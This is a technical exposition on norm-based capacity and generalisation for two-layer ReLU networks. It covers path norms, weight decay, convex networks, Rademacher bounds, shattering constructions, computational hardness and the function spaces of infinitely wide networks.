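Squaring both sets of weights thus produces an ℓ1 penalty, a penalty on absolute values. A squared penalty has little effect on a weight that is already small, because the slope of v² goes to 0 as v does. The slope of |v| stays at 1 in magnitude, so an ℓ1 penalty shrinks weights all the way to zero unless doing so would raise the training loss by more than it lowers the penalty. Weight decay can therefore set the weights of whole hidden units to zero at the minimum.

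The equivalence holds for the best solutions, which a given training run may not reach. Yang and colleagues point out that gradient descent with weight decay seldom produces solutions with many inactive units, even though such solutions exist. Their algorithm works directly on the products ‖u_j‖ |v_j| and reached sparse solutions much faster in their experiments. The theorem also does not show that training without weight decay, as in most of the experiments on width, implicitly introduces a similar penalty.

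With several outputs, the same inequality turns weight decay into a penalty on Σ_j ‖u_j‖ ‖v_j‖, the natural extension of the path norm. Without the ReLU, the smallest value of this sum over all factorisations of W is the trace norm of W. In this respect, the path norm for ReLU networks corresponds exactly to the trace norm for linear networks.

### Convex neural networks

Training a ReLU network is not a convex problem, because the score depends nonlinearly on the hidden weights. In 2005 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues avoided this difficulty with a "convex neural network". Its hidden layer contains a unit for every weight vector u in a fixed set, for example all vectors of length at most 1. Training adjusts only the output weights, with an ℓ1 penalty on them. The scores are linear in these weights, so with a convex loss the problem is convex, although it has infinitely many unknowns.

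Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, calls the smallest total output weight needed to represent a function its variation norm. For ReLU units with weight vectors of length 1, this is the function's smallest possible path norm when the width is unlimited.

An infinite hidden layer sounds impossible to train, but on n examples about n + 1 units are enough. Suppose a network has m active units, with m > n + 1 and every u_j of length 1. Look for changes c_j to the output weights that satisfy

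Σ_j c_j [u_j·x_i]_+ = 0 for each of the n examples, and Σ_j c_j sign(v_j) = 0

The first n equations keep all the training scores fixed, and the last keeps Σ_j |v_j| fixed as long as no output weight changes sign. These n + 1 linear equations have more than n + 1 unknowns, so they have a nonzero solution. We can move the output weights in that direction, or the opposite one, until the first of them reaches 0, and then delete its unit without changing the loss or the penalty. Repeating this leaves at most n + 1 units.

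For infinitely many units, Carathéodory's theorem on convex hulls replaces the step-by-step deletion. Rosset, Swirszcz and colleagues proved in *L1 Regularization in Infinite Dimensional Feature Spaces* (2007) that ℓ1 penalties still give sparse solutions in this setting. Bach lowers the count to n. If Σ_j |v_j| is already as small as the training scores allow, the last equation holds automatically, because otherwise a small change to the v_j in one direction or its opposite would reduce the sum.

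Once h > n, training with weight decay therefore has the same minimum as the convex network. For 50,000 MNIST images, width beyond about 50,000 units cannot lower the minimum. Below that width, extra units may lower it but cannot raise it, because an unused unit adds nothing to the objective. So the smallest path norm among networks that fit the training data never increases with width, while VC dimension does. Training may not find the weights with the smallest path norm, however, so the path norm of the weights it does find may still increase.

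The deletion argument preserves the scores only on the training examples, so the reduced network may give different predictions on new inputs. Two networks with the same training scores and the same path norm can still differ in their error on new data.

Convexity does not make the problem easy to solve. The usual methods build the network one unit at a time, and finding the best unit to add is NP-hard for ReLU. Bach looked for approximations that would give a provably polynomial-time algorithm but found none.

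Bach shows that if the hidden units are fixed in advance and only the output weights carry a squared penalty, the model with infinitely many units becomes a kernel method instead, meaning a linear method applied to a fixed transformation of the inputs. The norm it penalises is never smaller than the variation norm and can be far larger. For example, a single ReLU unit of length 1 has variation norm at most 1 but generally lies outside the kernel method's function class.

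### The group-norm family

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, placed these measures in one family. Write ‖u‖_p for (Σ_i |u_i|^p)^(1/p), which becomes the largest absolute value when p = ∞. Their group norms take the ℓp norm of the weights into each unit and then the ℓq norm of the results over units. For a two-layer network with one output, the version that multiplies the two layers together is

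G_{p,q} = ( Σ_j ‖u_j‖_p^q )^(1/q) × ‖v‖_p

When q = ∞, the first factor is the largest ‖u_j‖_p, so a limit on it applies to each hidden unit separately. This is per-unit regularisation. When p = q = 2, the measure combines all the squared weights in each layer, as weight decay does. Minimising G_{p,q} over all weights that compute the same function gives the path norms:

| p | q | Smallest value of G_{p,q} for a function | 1/p + 1/q |
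|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | its smallest ℓ1-path norm | 1 |
| 2 | ∞ | its smallest ℓ2-path norm | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | its smallest path norm | 1 |

The value in the last column determines how splitting units changes the measure. If we replace every hidden unit with k copies and divide the output weights by k, the first factor of G_{p,q} is multiplied by k^(1/q), the second by k^(1/p − 1), and the product by k^(1/p + 1/q − 1). When 1/p + 1/q is less than 1, splitting therefore drives the measure towards 0 as k grows, as it did for the ℓ2-path norm. Neyshabur and colleagues' capacity bound contains a compensating factor h^(1 − 1/p − 1/q) in these cases and does not depend on width in the others.

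They also remark that a per-unit ℓ2 limit is enough to control the capacity of two-layer networks at any width. This relies on the kernel view, in which the hidden units are fixed in advance. If the kernel gives equal weight to h such units, the kernel method penalises √h ‖v‖_2, so the norm already includes the width factor. An ordinary network can use copies of a unit, and the splitting example shows that the factor must then appear explicitly.

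The first two rows of the table show that path regularisation and per-unit regularisation agree at the best weights. For two layers, replacing each ‖u_j‖_p with the largest of them can only increase the sum over paths, so the path measure is never more than G_{p,∞}. Rescaling the units so that every ‖u_j‖_p equals 1 makes the two measures equal. In the worked example with p = 2, the per-unit measure is 5 × √5, about 11.18, and the ℓ2-path norm is 10.05. Rescaling each u_j to unit length changes the output weights to 10 and −1 and lowers the per-unit measure to 10.05.

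At other weights the two measures can differ greatly. A unit with very large incoming weights and an output weight of 0 raises the per-unit measure but doesn't affect the path measure or the function. The path measure is the more sensible one to compute for a trained network whose units haven't been rebalanced.

### Shared units and dependent paths

Neyshabur and colleagues also criticised these measures for not favouring networks that compute a useful feature once and use it in several places, which is a common explanation for why deep networks work well. They proved that any function has a network with the smallest possible per-unit norm, or equivalently path measure, in which every hidden unit feeds only one other unit. To build it, one gives each outgoing connection its own copy of the unit, with the same incoming weights. This leaves the product along every path unchanged, so the copying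 does not increase the measure.

The criticism does not apply to a two-layer network with one output, because each hidden unit has only one outgoing connection. With several outputs, it applies to the ℓ1- and ℓ2-path norms but not to Σ_j ‖u_j‖ ‖v_j‖, the measure that comes from weight decay. Suppose two outputs use the same hidden unit, whose incoming weight vector has length 1, and each has output weight 1. Sharing one unit adds √2, about 1.41, to this sum, while using two separate copies adds 2.

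Having several outputs also makes the paths depend on one another. A network with three inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs has six paths, but the products along four of them determine the other two by multiplication and division. A two-layer network with k outputs has dhk paths, of which h(d + k − 1) are independent. In the MNIST networks with 100 inputs and ten outputs, 109 of the 1,000 paths through each hidden unit are independent. Zheng and colleagues argue that a measure which counts all the paths gives a distorted picture of capacity, and they define a basis-path norm from an independent set. Recovering the other paths means multiplying by some of the products in this set and dividing by others. The norm is the largest value among the absolute values of the multipliers and the absolute logarithms of the divisors. It uses logarithms for the divisors because dividing by a product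 close to 0 would make other paths large. With one output, all dh paths are independent, so this objection to the path norm does not apply.

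## How a small path norm limits the generalisation gap

For the path norm, the proof that a low value guarantees a small generalisation gap goes through Rademacher complexity. Let F_B be the class of all two-layer ReLU networks, of any width, with path norm at most B, and suppose that every input in the sample S has length at most R. Then

Rad_S(F_B) ≤ 2BR/√n

Neither the width h nor the input dimension d appears on the right-hand side.

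### The proof in four steps

Neyshabur and colleagues proved a more general theorem in 2015 that also covers deeper networks. Lei and Xie (2026) sketch a shorter argument for two layers while deriving their own results in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*.

1. Pull out the norms. Let w_j = u_j/‖u_j‖, which has length 1, and a_j = |v_j| ‖u_j‖. Since [cz]_+ = c[z]_+ for c > 0, we can write f(x) = Σ_j ±a_j [w_j·x]_+, where each sign is that of v_j. The a_j add up to the path norm, so their sum is at most B.
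2. Replace the sum by its best unit. Fix the random signs σ_i and let g(w) = Σ_i σ_i [w·x_i]_+. Then Σ_i σ_i f(x_i) = Σ_j ±a_j g(w_j), which is at most B times the largest value of |g(w)| over all w of length at most 1. A network that puts its whole path norm on one unit reaches this value, so n Rad_S(F_B) = B E[max |g(w)|].
3. Remove the ReLU. Since g(0) = 0, the largest values of g and of −g are both at least 0, and max |g| is at most their sum. Flipping every σ_i turns g into −g and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so both have the same expectation, and E[max |g|] ≤ 2 E[max g]. The contraction lemma then allows us to replace [w·x_i]_+ with w·x_i, because the slope of the ReLU is never more than 1. This replacement can only raise the expected maximum.
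4. Bound the linear class. The largest value of w·(Σ_i σ_i x_i) over vectors w of length at most 1 is the length of Σ_i σ_i x_i. The cross terms σ_i σ_k average to 0, so the expected squared length is Σ_i ‖x_i‖², which is at most nR². The expected length is therefore at most R√n.

Together the steps give n Rad_S(F_B) ≤ 2BR√n, and dividing by n proves the bound.

The contraction lemma in step 3 works through the examples one at a time. Fix all the signs except σ_1, and let A(w) be the part of the sum that comes from the other examples. Averaging over σ_1 gives half the maximum, over pairs w and w′, of

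A(w) + A(w′) + [w·x_1]_+ − [w′·x_1]_+

The difference between the two ReLU outputs is at most |w·x_1 − w′·x_1|. Swapping w and w′ does not change A(w) + A(w′), so we can drop the absolute value. This leaves the same average with the ReLU removed from the first example. Repeating the step for the other examples removes their ReLUs too.

The bound stops depending on width in step 2, because the a_j sum to at most B for any number of units. A limit on the ℓ2-path norm controls this sum less tightly, so the same proof gives a bound with the extra factor √h.

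Putting the result into the margin bound for two classes gives

L(f) ≤ L̂_γ(f) + 4BR/(γ√n) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

for every f in F_B, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples needed therefore scales as B²R²/γ². With 13,007 training images scaled to length 1, the middle term is about 0.035 B/γ, whether the network has 64 hidden units or 262,144. It drops below 1 once B/γ is less than about 28. For the same numbers of units and images, the corresponding VC term ranged from 2.2 to 144. The theorem does not guarantee that a trained network has such a low ratio of path norm to margin.

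### The version for ℓ1-path norms

A similar bound holds for the ℓ1-path norm when each coordinate of every input is at most R_∞ in absolute value. Steps 1 to 3 still hold with ‖w‖_1 in place of the ordinary length. In step 4, the maximum of w·(Σ_i σ_i x_i) over vectors w with ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1 is the largest absolute value among the coordinates of Σ_i σ_i x_i. This is the maximum of 2d random sums, one for each coordinate and sign.

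To bound the expected maximum, one passes through the exponential function. For any λ > 0 and any N random sums s_1, …, s_N of this type,

E[max s_k] ≤ (1/λ) ln Σ_k E[e^(λ s_k)] ≤ (ln N)/λ + λnR_∞²/2

Choosing the best λ makes the right-hand side R_∞ √(2n ln N). If B_1 is the limit on the ℓ1-path norm, the result is

Rad_S ≤ 2 B_1 R_∞ √( 2 ln(2d) / n )

Using ℓ1 norms adds a factor of √(ln d) to the bound, which grows very slowly with d. Li, Ma and Wu (2020), in *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms*, state the bound with 2d + 2 instead of 2d because they treat each unit's constant term as the weight on an extra input.

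Which version is better depends on the weights. For images with 1,024 pixels, all with values near 1, R is about 32, R_∞ is about 1, and the factor √(2 ln 2,048) is about 3.9. If each hidden unit uses only one pixel, its ℓ1 norm equals its length, and the ℓ1 version is better by a factor of about 8. If each unit spreads its weight evenly over all the pixels, the ℓ1-path norm is 32 times the path norm, and the ordinary version is better by a factor of about 4.

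### Why the rate is right

The upper bound could be far too large if the proof had given away something important. To check, we can look for a simpler class inside F_B. Since t = [t]_+ − [−t]_+, two hidden units with weight vectors w and −w and output weights 1 and −1 compute the linear function w·x. Their path norm is 2‖w‖. The class F_B therefore contains every linear predictor with ‖w‖ ≤ B/2, and its Rademacher complexity is at least theirs:

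Rad_S(F_B) ≥ (B/2n) E‖Σ_i σ_i x_i‖

By the Khintchine–Kahane inequality, the expected length is at least √(Σ_i ‖x_i‖²)/√2. If every input has length R, this gives a lower bound of BR/(2√2 √n), so the upper bound is too large by a factor of at most 4√2, about 5.7. Lei and Xie use the same identity to prove a lower bound for networks measured from their starting weights.

For the four training inputs in the toy case, we can compute the Rademacher complexity exactly. A hidden unit can be on for at most two of the four inputs, which must be neighbours on the square. If two neighbours have the same random sign, max |g| is 2. Otherwise the signs alternate around the square, as they do in 2 of the 16 draws, and max |g| is √2. The average of max |g| is about 1.93, and the Rademacher complexity is B/4 times this, or about 0.48B. This lies between the lower bound of about 0.30B given by the linear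 predictors and the upper bound of about 1.41B.

The toy labels alternate around the square, so a single unit correlates as poorly with them as it can with any labelling, which determines the smallest path norm that fits them. By step 2, with the labels in place of the random signs, Σ_i y_i f(x_i) is at most √2 times the path norm. If all four examples have margin 2, the sum is 8, so the path norm must be at least 8/√2 = 4√2. Network A has this path norm, so no network of any width can achieve the same margins with a smaller one.

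A matching lower bound on Rademacher complexity does not always mean that learning requires as many examples as the upper bound suggests. In *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022) point out that the Rademacher complexity of a class grows with the size of its outputs, even when the loss ignores how large a correct score is. For example, linear predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ B have complexity of order B/√n on n inputs of length at most 1. But in d dimensions they can shatter at most about min(d, B²/ε²) points with margin ε. When d is small and B is large, this minimum is d, and the norm-based bound overstates how many examples learning needs.

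### Other norms and more layers

The 2015 theorem of Neyshabur and colleagues covers the whole group-norm family. For a network with L layers, G_{p,q} becomes a product of L layer norms instead of two. If it is at most B and no layer has more than h units, then for finite p

Rad_S ≤ B (2h^e)^(L−1) × Rad_lin, with e = max(0, 1 − 1/p − 1/q)

Here Rad_lin is the Rademacher complexity of linear predictors with ‖w‖_p ≤ 1 on the same inputs. Width disappears when 1/p + 1/q is at least 1:

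| p | q | What the norm limits | Width factor for two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Absolute values of all weights in a layer | None |
| 2 | 2 | Squares of all weights in a layer | None |
| 1 | ∞ | Absolute values of the weights into each unit | None |
| 2 | ∞ | Squares of the weights into each unit | √h |
| 3 | 3 | Cubes of the absolute weights in a layer | h^(1/3) |

After rebalancing, the case p = q = 2 covers the path norm. The exponent e comes from generalising step 2. When 1/p + 1/q ≥ 1, putting all of a limited norm on one unit gives the largest output. Otherwise, spreading it over h identical units increases the output by a factor of h^e. When p is above 2, Rad_lin also falls more slowly, as 1/n^(1/p). Halving it takes eight times as many examples for p = 3, compared with four times as many for p = 2.

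With more layers, the width factor compounds. For p = 2 and q = ∞, a network with five layers of 1,000 units has a factor of 1,000² = 1,000,000. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that this dependence on width is unavoidable. If one makes h copies of a two-layer network's output unit and adds a third layer that averages them, the signs and margins on the points of interest stay the same, but the product of norms falls by a factor of h^e. By increasing h, one can shatter any number of points with an arbitrarily small norm, so a limit on the norm gives no guarantee, as with the ℓ2-path norm for two layers.

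The factor 2^(L−1) remains even for norms that remove the dependence on width, because the proof repeats step 3 at every hidden layer. Neyshabur and colleagues gave an example with three data points in which one more ReLU layer raises the complexity by a factor of 13/12, so a layer-by-layer argument must allow some growth. If one limits the total size of the weights instead of the product, the number of examples must grow at least roughly as the limit to the power L/2, because the scales of the layers multiply.

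Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, reduced the factor 2^(L−1) to √(2L ln 2) + 1, which grows as √L, for products of Frobenius norms (the Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries). They used the exponential function as in the ℓ1 proof. Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, but inside a logarithm, so the L factors add only L ln 2. Choosing the best λ turns this into a square root. For two layers the new factor is 2.7, slightly worse than 2, but for ten layers it is 4.7 instead of 512.

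Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, showed that even the √L factor is often unnecessary. The depth factor in his bound depends on the ratio of each matrix's spectral norm (the most it can stretch a vector) to its Frobenius norm. If every ratio is at most 1/2, the factor stays below 15√2 at any depth. The ratio is close to 1 only for matrices close to rank 1. For the ℓ1-path norm, Theisen, Klusowski and colleagues (2019), in *Global Capacity Measures for Deep ReLU Networks via Path Sampling*, replaced the exponential factor with one of order L^(3/2), but their bound also contains a measure of the network's effective width. The norms in all these bounds can still be large. As Golowich and colleagues point out, if every layer has a Frobenius norm of at least 2, the product of the norms is at least 2^L.

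### Shattering the corners of a cube

The linear predictors inside F_B give a lower bound on complexity, but they cannot shatter many points in few dimensions. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore constructed a network with one hidden unit for each point. The points are the n = 2^d corners of the cube {±1}^d, and the unit for corner s has weight vector s. The inner product s·x is d when x = s and falls by 2 for each coordinate in which x and s differ, so it is at most d − 2 at every other corner.

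The unit should output a positive value only at its own corner, and for this it needs a constant term, or bias, of −(d − 1). The published proof leaves this bias implicit. With it, the unit computes

[s·x − (d − 1)]_+

which is 1 at s and 0 at all other corners. In three dimensions, for example, the unit for (1, 1, −1) computes [x_1 + x_2 − x_3 − 2]_+. Setting each output weight to the desired label, +1 or −1, then gives every corner its label with margin 1.

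The biases are essential, because without them a two-layer ReLU network cannot fit some labellings at any width. One example labels each corner of the cube {−1, 1}^3 by the product x_1x_2x_3. Opposite corners have opposite labels, so if a network f fitted them all, f(x) − f(−x) would also have the right sign at every corner. Without biases, this difference equals Σ_j v_j (u_j·x), which is linear in x, and no linear function has the right sign at every corner.

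If we treat the bias as the weight on a constant input of 1, the weights into each unit have absolute values adding up to d + (d − 1). The ℓ1-path norm of the whole network is therefore

2^d (2d − 1) = n(2 log₂ n − 1)

Without the biases, the ℓ1-path norm would be d·2^d, the value in the published theorem for this norm. In ten dimensions, the network shatters 1,024 points with a norm of 19,456, far more than the upper bound on complexity requires. Shattering with margin 1 means that, for every draw of the random signs, some network in the class has a correlation of at least 1 with them. The Rademacher complexity must therefore be at least 1, and the bound of Li and colleagues then requires a norm of only about 6.4.

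The number of points shattered in this construction grows almost linearly with the norm, while the upper bound grows with its square. Neyshabur and colleagues suspected that the exponent in their theorem could be improved. For the path norm in high dimensions, however, the square is correct. Given n perpendicular inputs x_i of length R with labels y_i = ±1, the vector w = Σ_i y_i x_i/R² satisfies w·x_i = y_i and has length √n/R. Two hidden units can compute w·x with path norm 2√n/R, so a class with path norm at most B can shatter about B²R²/4 points with margin 1.

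This argument works only when the input dimension is at least the number of points. For a fixed, smaller dimension, Vardi and colleagues proved that networks with path norm at most B can shatter about min(hd, BR√d/γ) points with margin γ, up to logarithmic factors, as long as this number is larger than a constant times d. The first term is roughly the number of weights, and the second grows only linearly with B. They knew of no matching upper bound and left open whether a small input dimension reduces the number of examples needed.

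### Why the spectral norm of the hidden layer is not enough

Let U be the matrix whose rows are the hidden weight vectors u_j. Limiting its spectral norm is a weaker condition than limiting its Frobenius norm and allows many more networks, since the Frobenius norm can be as much as √h times the spectral norm. If the hidden units were linear, the weaker condition would be enough to limit the generalisation gap, because the network would compute v·(Ux), a linear predictor of norm at most ‖v‖ times the spectral norm of U, whatever the width.

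With ReLU units, Vardi and colleagues proved that this fails. Suppose that ‖v‖ ≤ b, the spectral norm of U is at most s, and inputs have length at most R. If the input dimension is high enough, such networks can shatter at least

c (bsR)² h/ε²

points with margin ε, for some constant c, provided this number is not too small. It is proportional to the width. Golowich and colleagues had already found that width matters when only the spectral norms are limited, but their construction used several outputs and bounded Rademacher complexity instead of the number of shattered points.

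A matrix of random signs shows where the dependence on width comes from. Suppose an h × h matrix has entries ±1/√h, with each sign chosen by a fair coin. Its spectral norm is typically below a constant that does not depend on h, because positive and negative entries largely cancel when the matrix acts on a vector. Two ReLU units for each original one are enough to replace every entry with its absolute value, 1/√h. The new matrix stretches the vector (1, 1, …, 1) by a factor of √h.

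If every output weight is 1/√h and the inputs are the h coordinate vectors, a network with linear hidden units has a typical output of size about 1/√h, because the signs cancel. With absolute values, every output is exactly 1. The path norm reflects this difference. Each row of the matrix has length 1, so building each absolute value from a pair of ReLU units gives a path norm of 2√h, even though the spectral norm stays constant.

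Vardi and colleagues also showed that limiting the Frobenius norm of U, together with ‖v‖, gives a bound that does not depend on width for any activation whose slope is bounded and whose value at 0 is 0. Up to logarithmic factors, this bound has the same form as the ReLU bound, but the proof cannot use step 1, because other activations do not allow the norms to be pulled out. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound for deeper networks that is independent of network size and requires limits on the Frobenius norm of only the first layer and the spectral norms of the rest.

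For sufficiently smooth activations, the spectral norm is enough. In the random-sign example, the hidden units receive inputs of size 1/√h. Near 0, a smooth function is almost a straight line, so for large h the hidden layer behaves almost linearly and the signs cancel again. The ReLU has a corner at 0, and the corner looks the same at every scale. Vardi and colleagues made this precise for activations with a power series Σ_k a_k z^k that has no constant term and converges for |z| ≤ sR. The Rademacher complexity is at most ε once

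n ≥ ( b Σ_k |a_k| (sR)^k / ε )²

The width is absent, but the sum can be very large. For a smoothed version of the ReLU with a sharpness parameter r, they bound it by

sR/2 + r(sR)² e^((rsR)²)/√π

When sR = 1, this is about 2 for r = 1 and about 13,700 for r = 3. As r increases, the smoothed function approaches the ReLU and the bound grows without limit, so it gives no guarantee for the ReLU itself.

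### Few examples but no efficient algorithm

All these bounds concern how many examples one needs, not how long it takes to find a good network. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that finding a good network can take a long time even when few examples are needed. Their argument uses intersections of halfspaces. An input x from {±1}^d gets label +1 only if w_i·x > 0 for each of k vectors w_1, …, w_k, all with entries ±1.

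A small network can represent such a rule. Because every w_i·x is a whole number, the difference

[w_i·x]_+ − [w_i·x − 1]_+

is 1 when the i-th condition holds and 0 when it fails. Adding up the k differences counts how many conditions hold. The published construction stops there, but to obtain the right sign the network also needs a constant term in its output. Doubling the count and subtracting 2k − 1 gives exactly 1 when all the conditions hold and −1 or less otherwise. If we implement this constant with another hidden unit, the ℓ1-path norm is 4kd + 4k − 1.

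There are at most 2^(dk) such rules, so the finite-class bound applies. With d = 100, k = 10 and δ = 0.05, about 35,000 examples reduce its added term to 0.1. The ℓ1-path-norm bound would require about 277 billion examples, though this number still grows only polynomially with d and k.

No efficient algorithm is likely to find a good predictor from those examples in every case. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov proved in 2006 that if k grows as any fixed positive power of d, a polynomial-time algorithm for learning these intersections would also efficiently solve a problem about finding short vectors in lattices, which they assumed to be intractable. Their result holds even if the algorithm may return predictors other than intersections of halfspaces. Since networks with an ℓ1-path norm of order kd can represent the intersections, Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that, under the same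 assumption, for any ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all functions with ℓ1-path norm up to d^(1+ε). Allowing unlimited width makes the class convex, but this hardness result still applies.

They left open whether efficient learning is possible when the norm grows more slowly than d. The result also concerns the hardest input distributions and the hardest rules in the class, so it is compatible with gradient descent quickly fitting handwritten digits.

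## Which functions have a small path norm, and when VC dimension does better

The margin bound helps only if functions that fit real data have a small path norm. The relevant quantity is therefore the smallest path norm among networks of any width that compute a given function, extended to functions that such networks can only approximate. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact formula for this quantity for functions of one input.

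### Functions on a line

Give each hidden unit a constant term b_j and the output a constant c, and leave both out of the norm:

f(x) = c + Σ_j v_j [u_j x + b_j]_+

The least path norm is then

max( ∫ |f''(x)| dx , |f'(−∞) + f'(+∞)| )

The integral is the total change in slope, which for a piecewise linear function is the sum of the absolute changes in slope at the corners. The other term adds the slopes at the far left and far right.

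To see why, we can rescale the units so that every u_j is 1 or −1. In either case, the slope of f changes by v_j as x passes the unit's corner from left to right. The path norm is now Σ_j |v_j|, so it is at least the total change of slope. Far to the right, only the units with u_j = 1 are on, so the slope is the sum of their v_j. Far to the left, only the units with u_j = −1 are on, so the slope is minus the sum of their v_j. The sum of these two end slopes is therefore at most Σ_j |v_j| in absolute value.

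A network can reach the larger of these two limits. Splitting the weight at a corner between two units that face opposite ways keeps the change of slope there but alters the slopes at the two ends. Such splits can give the end slopes any sum between minus and plus the total change of slope. If the sum must be larger in absolute value, the pair t[x]_+ − t[−x]_+ = tx makes up the difference, adding 2t to the sum and 2|t| to the norm.

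The function |x| has least norm 2 because its slope changes by 2, from −1 to 1. The function x also has least norm 2 because its slopes at the two ends are both 1 and add up to 2, even though its slope never changes.

Savarese and colleagues warn that penalising the constant terms would substantially change the formula. The Rademacher bound includes those terms, but if the inputs and the corners all lie between −1 and 1, this at most doubles the product BR in the bound.

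Joining a set of points with straight lines, with well-chosen outer slopes, gives the least norm of any function through those points. Other functions can have the same norm. Take the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The straight pieces have slopes 0, 1 and 2, so the norm is 2. If the parabola (x − 1)² replaces the middle piece, the function still passes through the points and its slope still rises from 0 to 2, so its norm is also 2. At x = 1.5, the first function equals 0.5 and the second equals 0.25. Savarese and colleagues found another example when they fitted ten points using slight weight decay. Networks with 20 and 100 hidden units both reached the least possible norm, 4.35, but computed different functions.

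### A spike and a gentle curve

Suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1. A spike of half-width ε is 0 up to x = −ε, climbs in a straight line to 1 at x = 0, falls back to 0 at x = ε and stays there. Three hidden units compute it:

f(x) = (1/ε) ( [x + ε]_+ − 2[x]_+ + [x − ε]_+ )

The slope changes by 1/ε, −2/ε and 1/ε, so the path norm is 4/ε (400 at ε = 0.01), and no wider network can lower it.

The VC dimension of three-unit networks on the line is small, at most five. Their functions have at most three corners, so at most four straight pieces, each of which crosses zero at most once. Alternating labels on six points would need five crossings, so these networks cannot shatter six points.

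The gentle curve is 0 up to x = −1, rises smoothly as (1 + sin(πx/2))/2, and stays at 1 from x = 1 on. Its slope climbs from 0 to π/4 and falls back to 0, so its least path norm is π/2, about 1.57. A network with a million hidden units can approximate the curve by a million short chords. Each chord's slope equals the curve's slope at some point between the chord's ends, so the total change of slope is no larger than the curve's, and the least path norm is still at most π/2. But networks of this width can shatter a million points, by the construction of Zhang and colleagues.

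To turn both functions into classifiers, subtract ½. For the spike, the margin is ½ at the peak and outside the spike. For the curve, it is at least ¼ if no input lies within ⅓ of the origin. Dropping constants as before, capacity scales as the VC dimension by one measure and as the square of the path norm over the margin by the other:

| Function | Path norm | Margin | Capacity from the norm | Capacity from VC dimension |
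|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike, ε = 0.01, three units | 400 | ½ | 640,000 | at most 5 |
| Gentle curve, a million units | 1.57 | ¼ | 39 | about 1,000,000 |

So neither measure is always better. The spike's norm is large only relative to the range of the inputs. If all the inputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01, the product BR would be 4 instead of 400.

With one input, a narrow network would approximate the curve almost as well as the million-unit one, and its VC bound would be much lower. With many inputs, the number of units needed for a good approximation depends on the function.

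### Many input dimensions

If f(x) depends only on w·x for some vector w of length 1, its path norm is the same as in one dimension, because every hidden unit can use w or −w as its weight vector. With 1,024 inputs and a million hidden units, the product dh of these two numbers is about a billion, while the gentle curve's path norm is still 1.57.

For other functions, one needs a space of infinitely wide networks. E, Ma and Wu (2018), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks*, consider functions that are averages of ReLU units:

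f(x) = average of a(w) [w·x]_+ over a probability distribution of vectors w with ‖w‖_1 = 1

The Barron space, named after the statistician Andrew Barron, is the set of functions for which a(w) can have a finite mean square. The Barron norm of f is the smallest possible root mean square of a(w), and it is at most the ℓ1-path norm of any network that computes f. On a ball, the Barron space contains the same functions as the space defined by Bach's variation norm, and the two norms agree up to factors that depend on d.

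Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extended the one-dimensional formula using the Radon transform, which medical scanners also rely on. It replaces f by its integrals over all hyperplanes. Write Rf(w, b) for the integral over the hyperplane w·x = b, where w has length 1. If d is odd, f and its derivatives of order d + 1 are integrable, and the network may add a linear function of x free of charge, the least path norm is

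1/(2(2π)^(d−1)) × ∫∫ |∂^(d+1) Rf(w, b) / ∂b^(d+1)| db dw

The derivation works backwards from the function to the weights:

1. A ReLU unit is flat or linear except along one hyperplane, where it bends. Its second derivatives vanish everywhere else.
2. The sum of the second derivatives of f at a point x therefore adds up the output weights of all the units whose hyperplanes pass through x.
3. Knowing this sum at every x is enough to recover the weights, by a standard inversion formula for the Radon transform.
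4. The total absolute weight is the norm.

For d = 1, the formula again gives ∫ |f''(x)| dx. Parhi and Nowak (2021) showed in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* that the functions with finite norm in this sense are exactly those in the variation space. *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* notes that on a bounded region, it is enough for the function to have an extension with finite norm.

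Spikes have large norms in every dimension. Shrinking a bump to radius ε without lowering it multiplies the norm by 1/ε. For the bump (1 − ‖x‖²)² in three dimensions, set to zero beyond radius 1, Ongie and colleagues' formula gives about 46, so the shrunken version has norm about 46/ε. They consider this growth desirable, because otherwise the fit with the smallest norm could consist of a separate spike at every training point.

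In higher dimensions, a bump must be smoother to have a finite norm. The same bump has infinite norm in five dimensions. For odd d ≥ 3, (1 − ‖x‖²)^k has a finite norm only if k ≥ (d + 1)/2. Corners are also more of a problem in two dimensions than in one. The pyramid max(0, 1 − |x| − |y|) has infinite norm by a theorem of Ongie and colleagues, although a network with two hidden layers computes it exactly with five units, four for the absolute values and one for the cut-off. A small path norm therefore suits functions that are very smooth or that vary in only a few directions, and some simple shapes are neither.

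### How many units and how much norm an approximation needs

A network of moderate size can approximate a function in the Barron space. E and colleagues proved that if f has Barron norm M and the inputs lie in [−1, 1]^d, some network of width h has mean squared error at most 3M²/h and ℓ1-path norm at most 2M. The root-mean-square error of such networks therefore falls at least as fast as 1/√h in any dimension. With M = 1 and 10,000 units, it is at most about 0.017.

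The proof draws h weight vectors at random from the distribution that defines f and averages the corresponding units. The expected squared error of this average is at most M²/h, and its expected path norm is at most M. By Markov's inequality, the squared error reaches 3M²/h with probability at most 1/3, and the path norm reaches 2M with probability at most 1/2. These probabilities add up to less than 1, so some draw has squared error below 3M²/h and path norm below 2M.

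The best possible rate is slightly faster. Parhi and Nowak give a worst-case error of order h^(−(d+3)/(2d)), which is h^(−2) when d = 1 and approaches h^(−1/2) as d grows.

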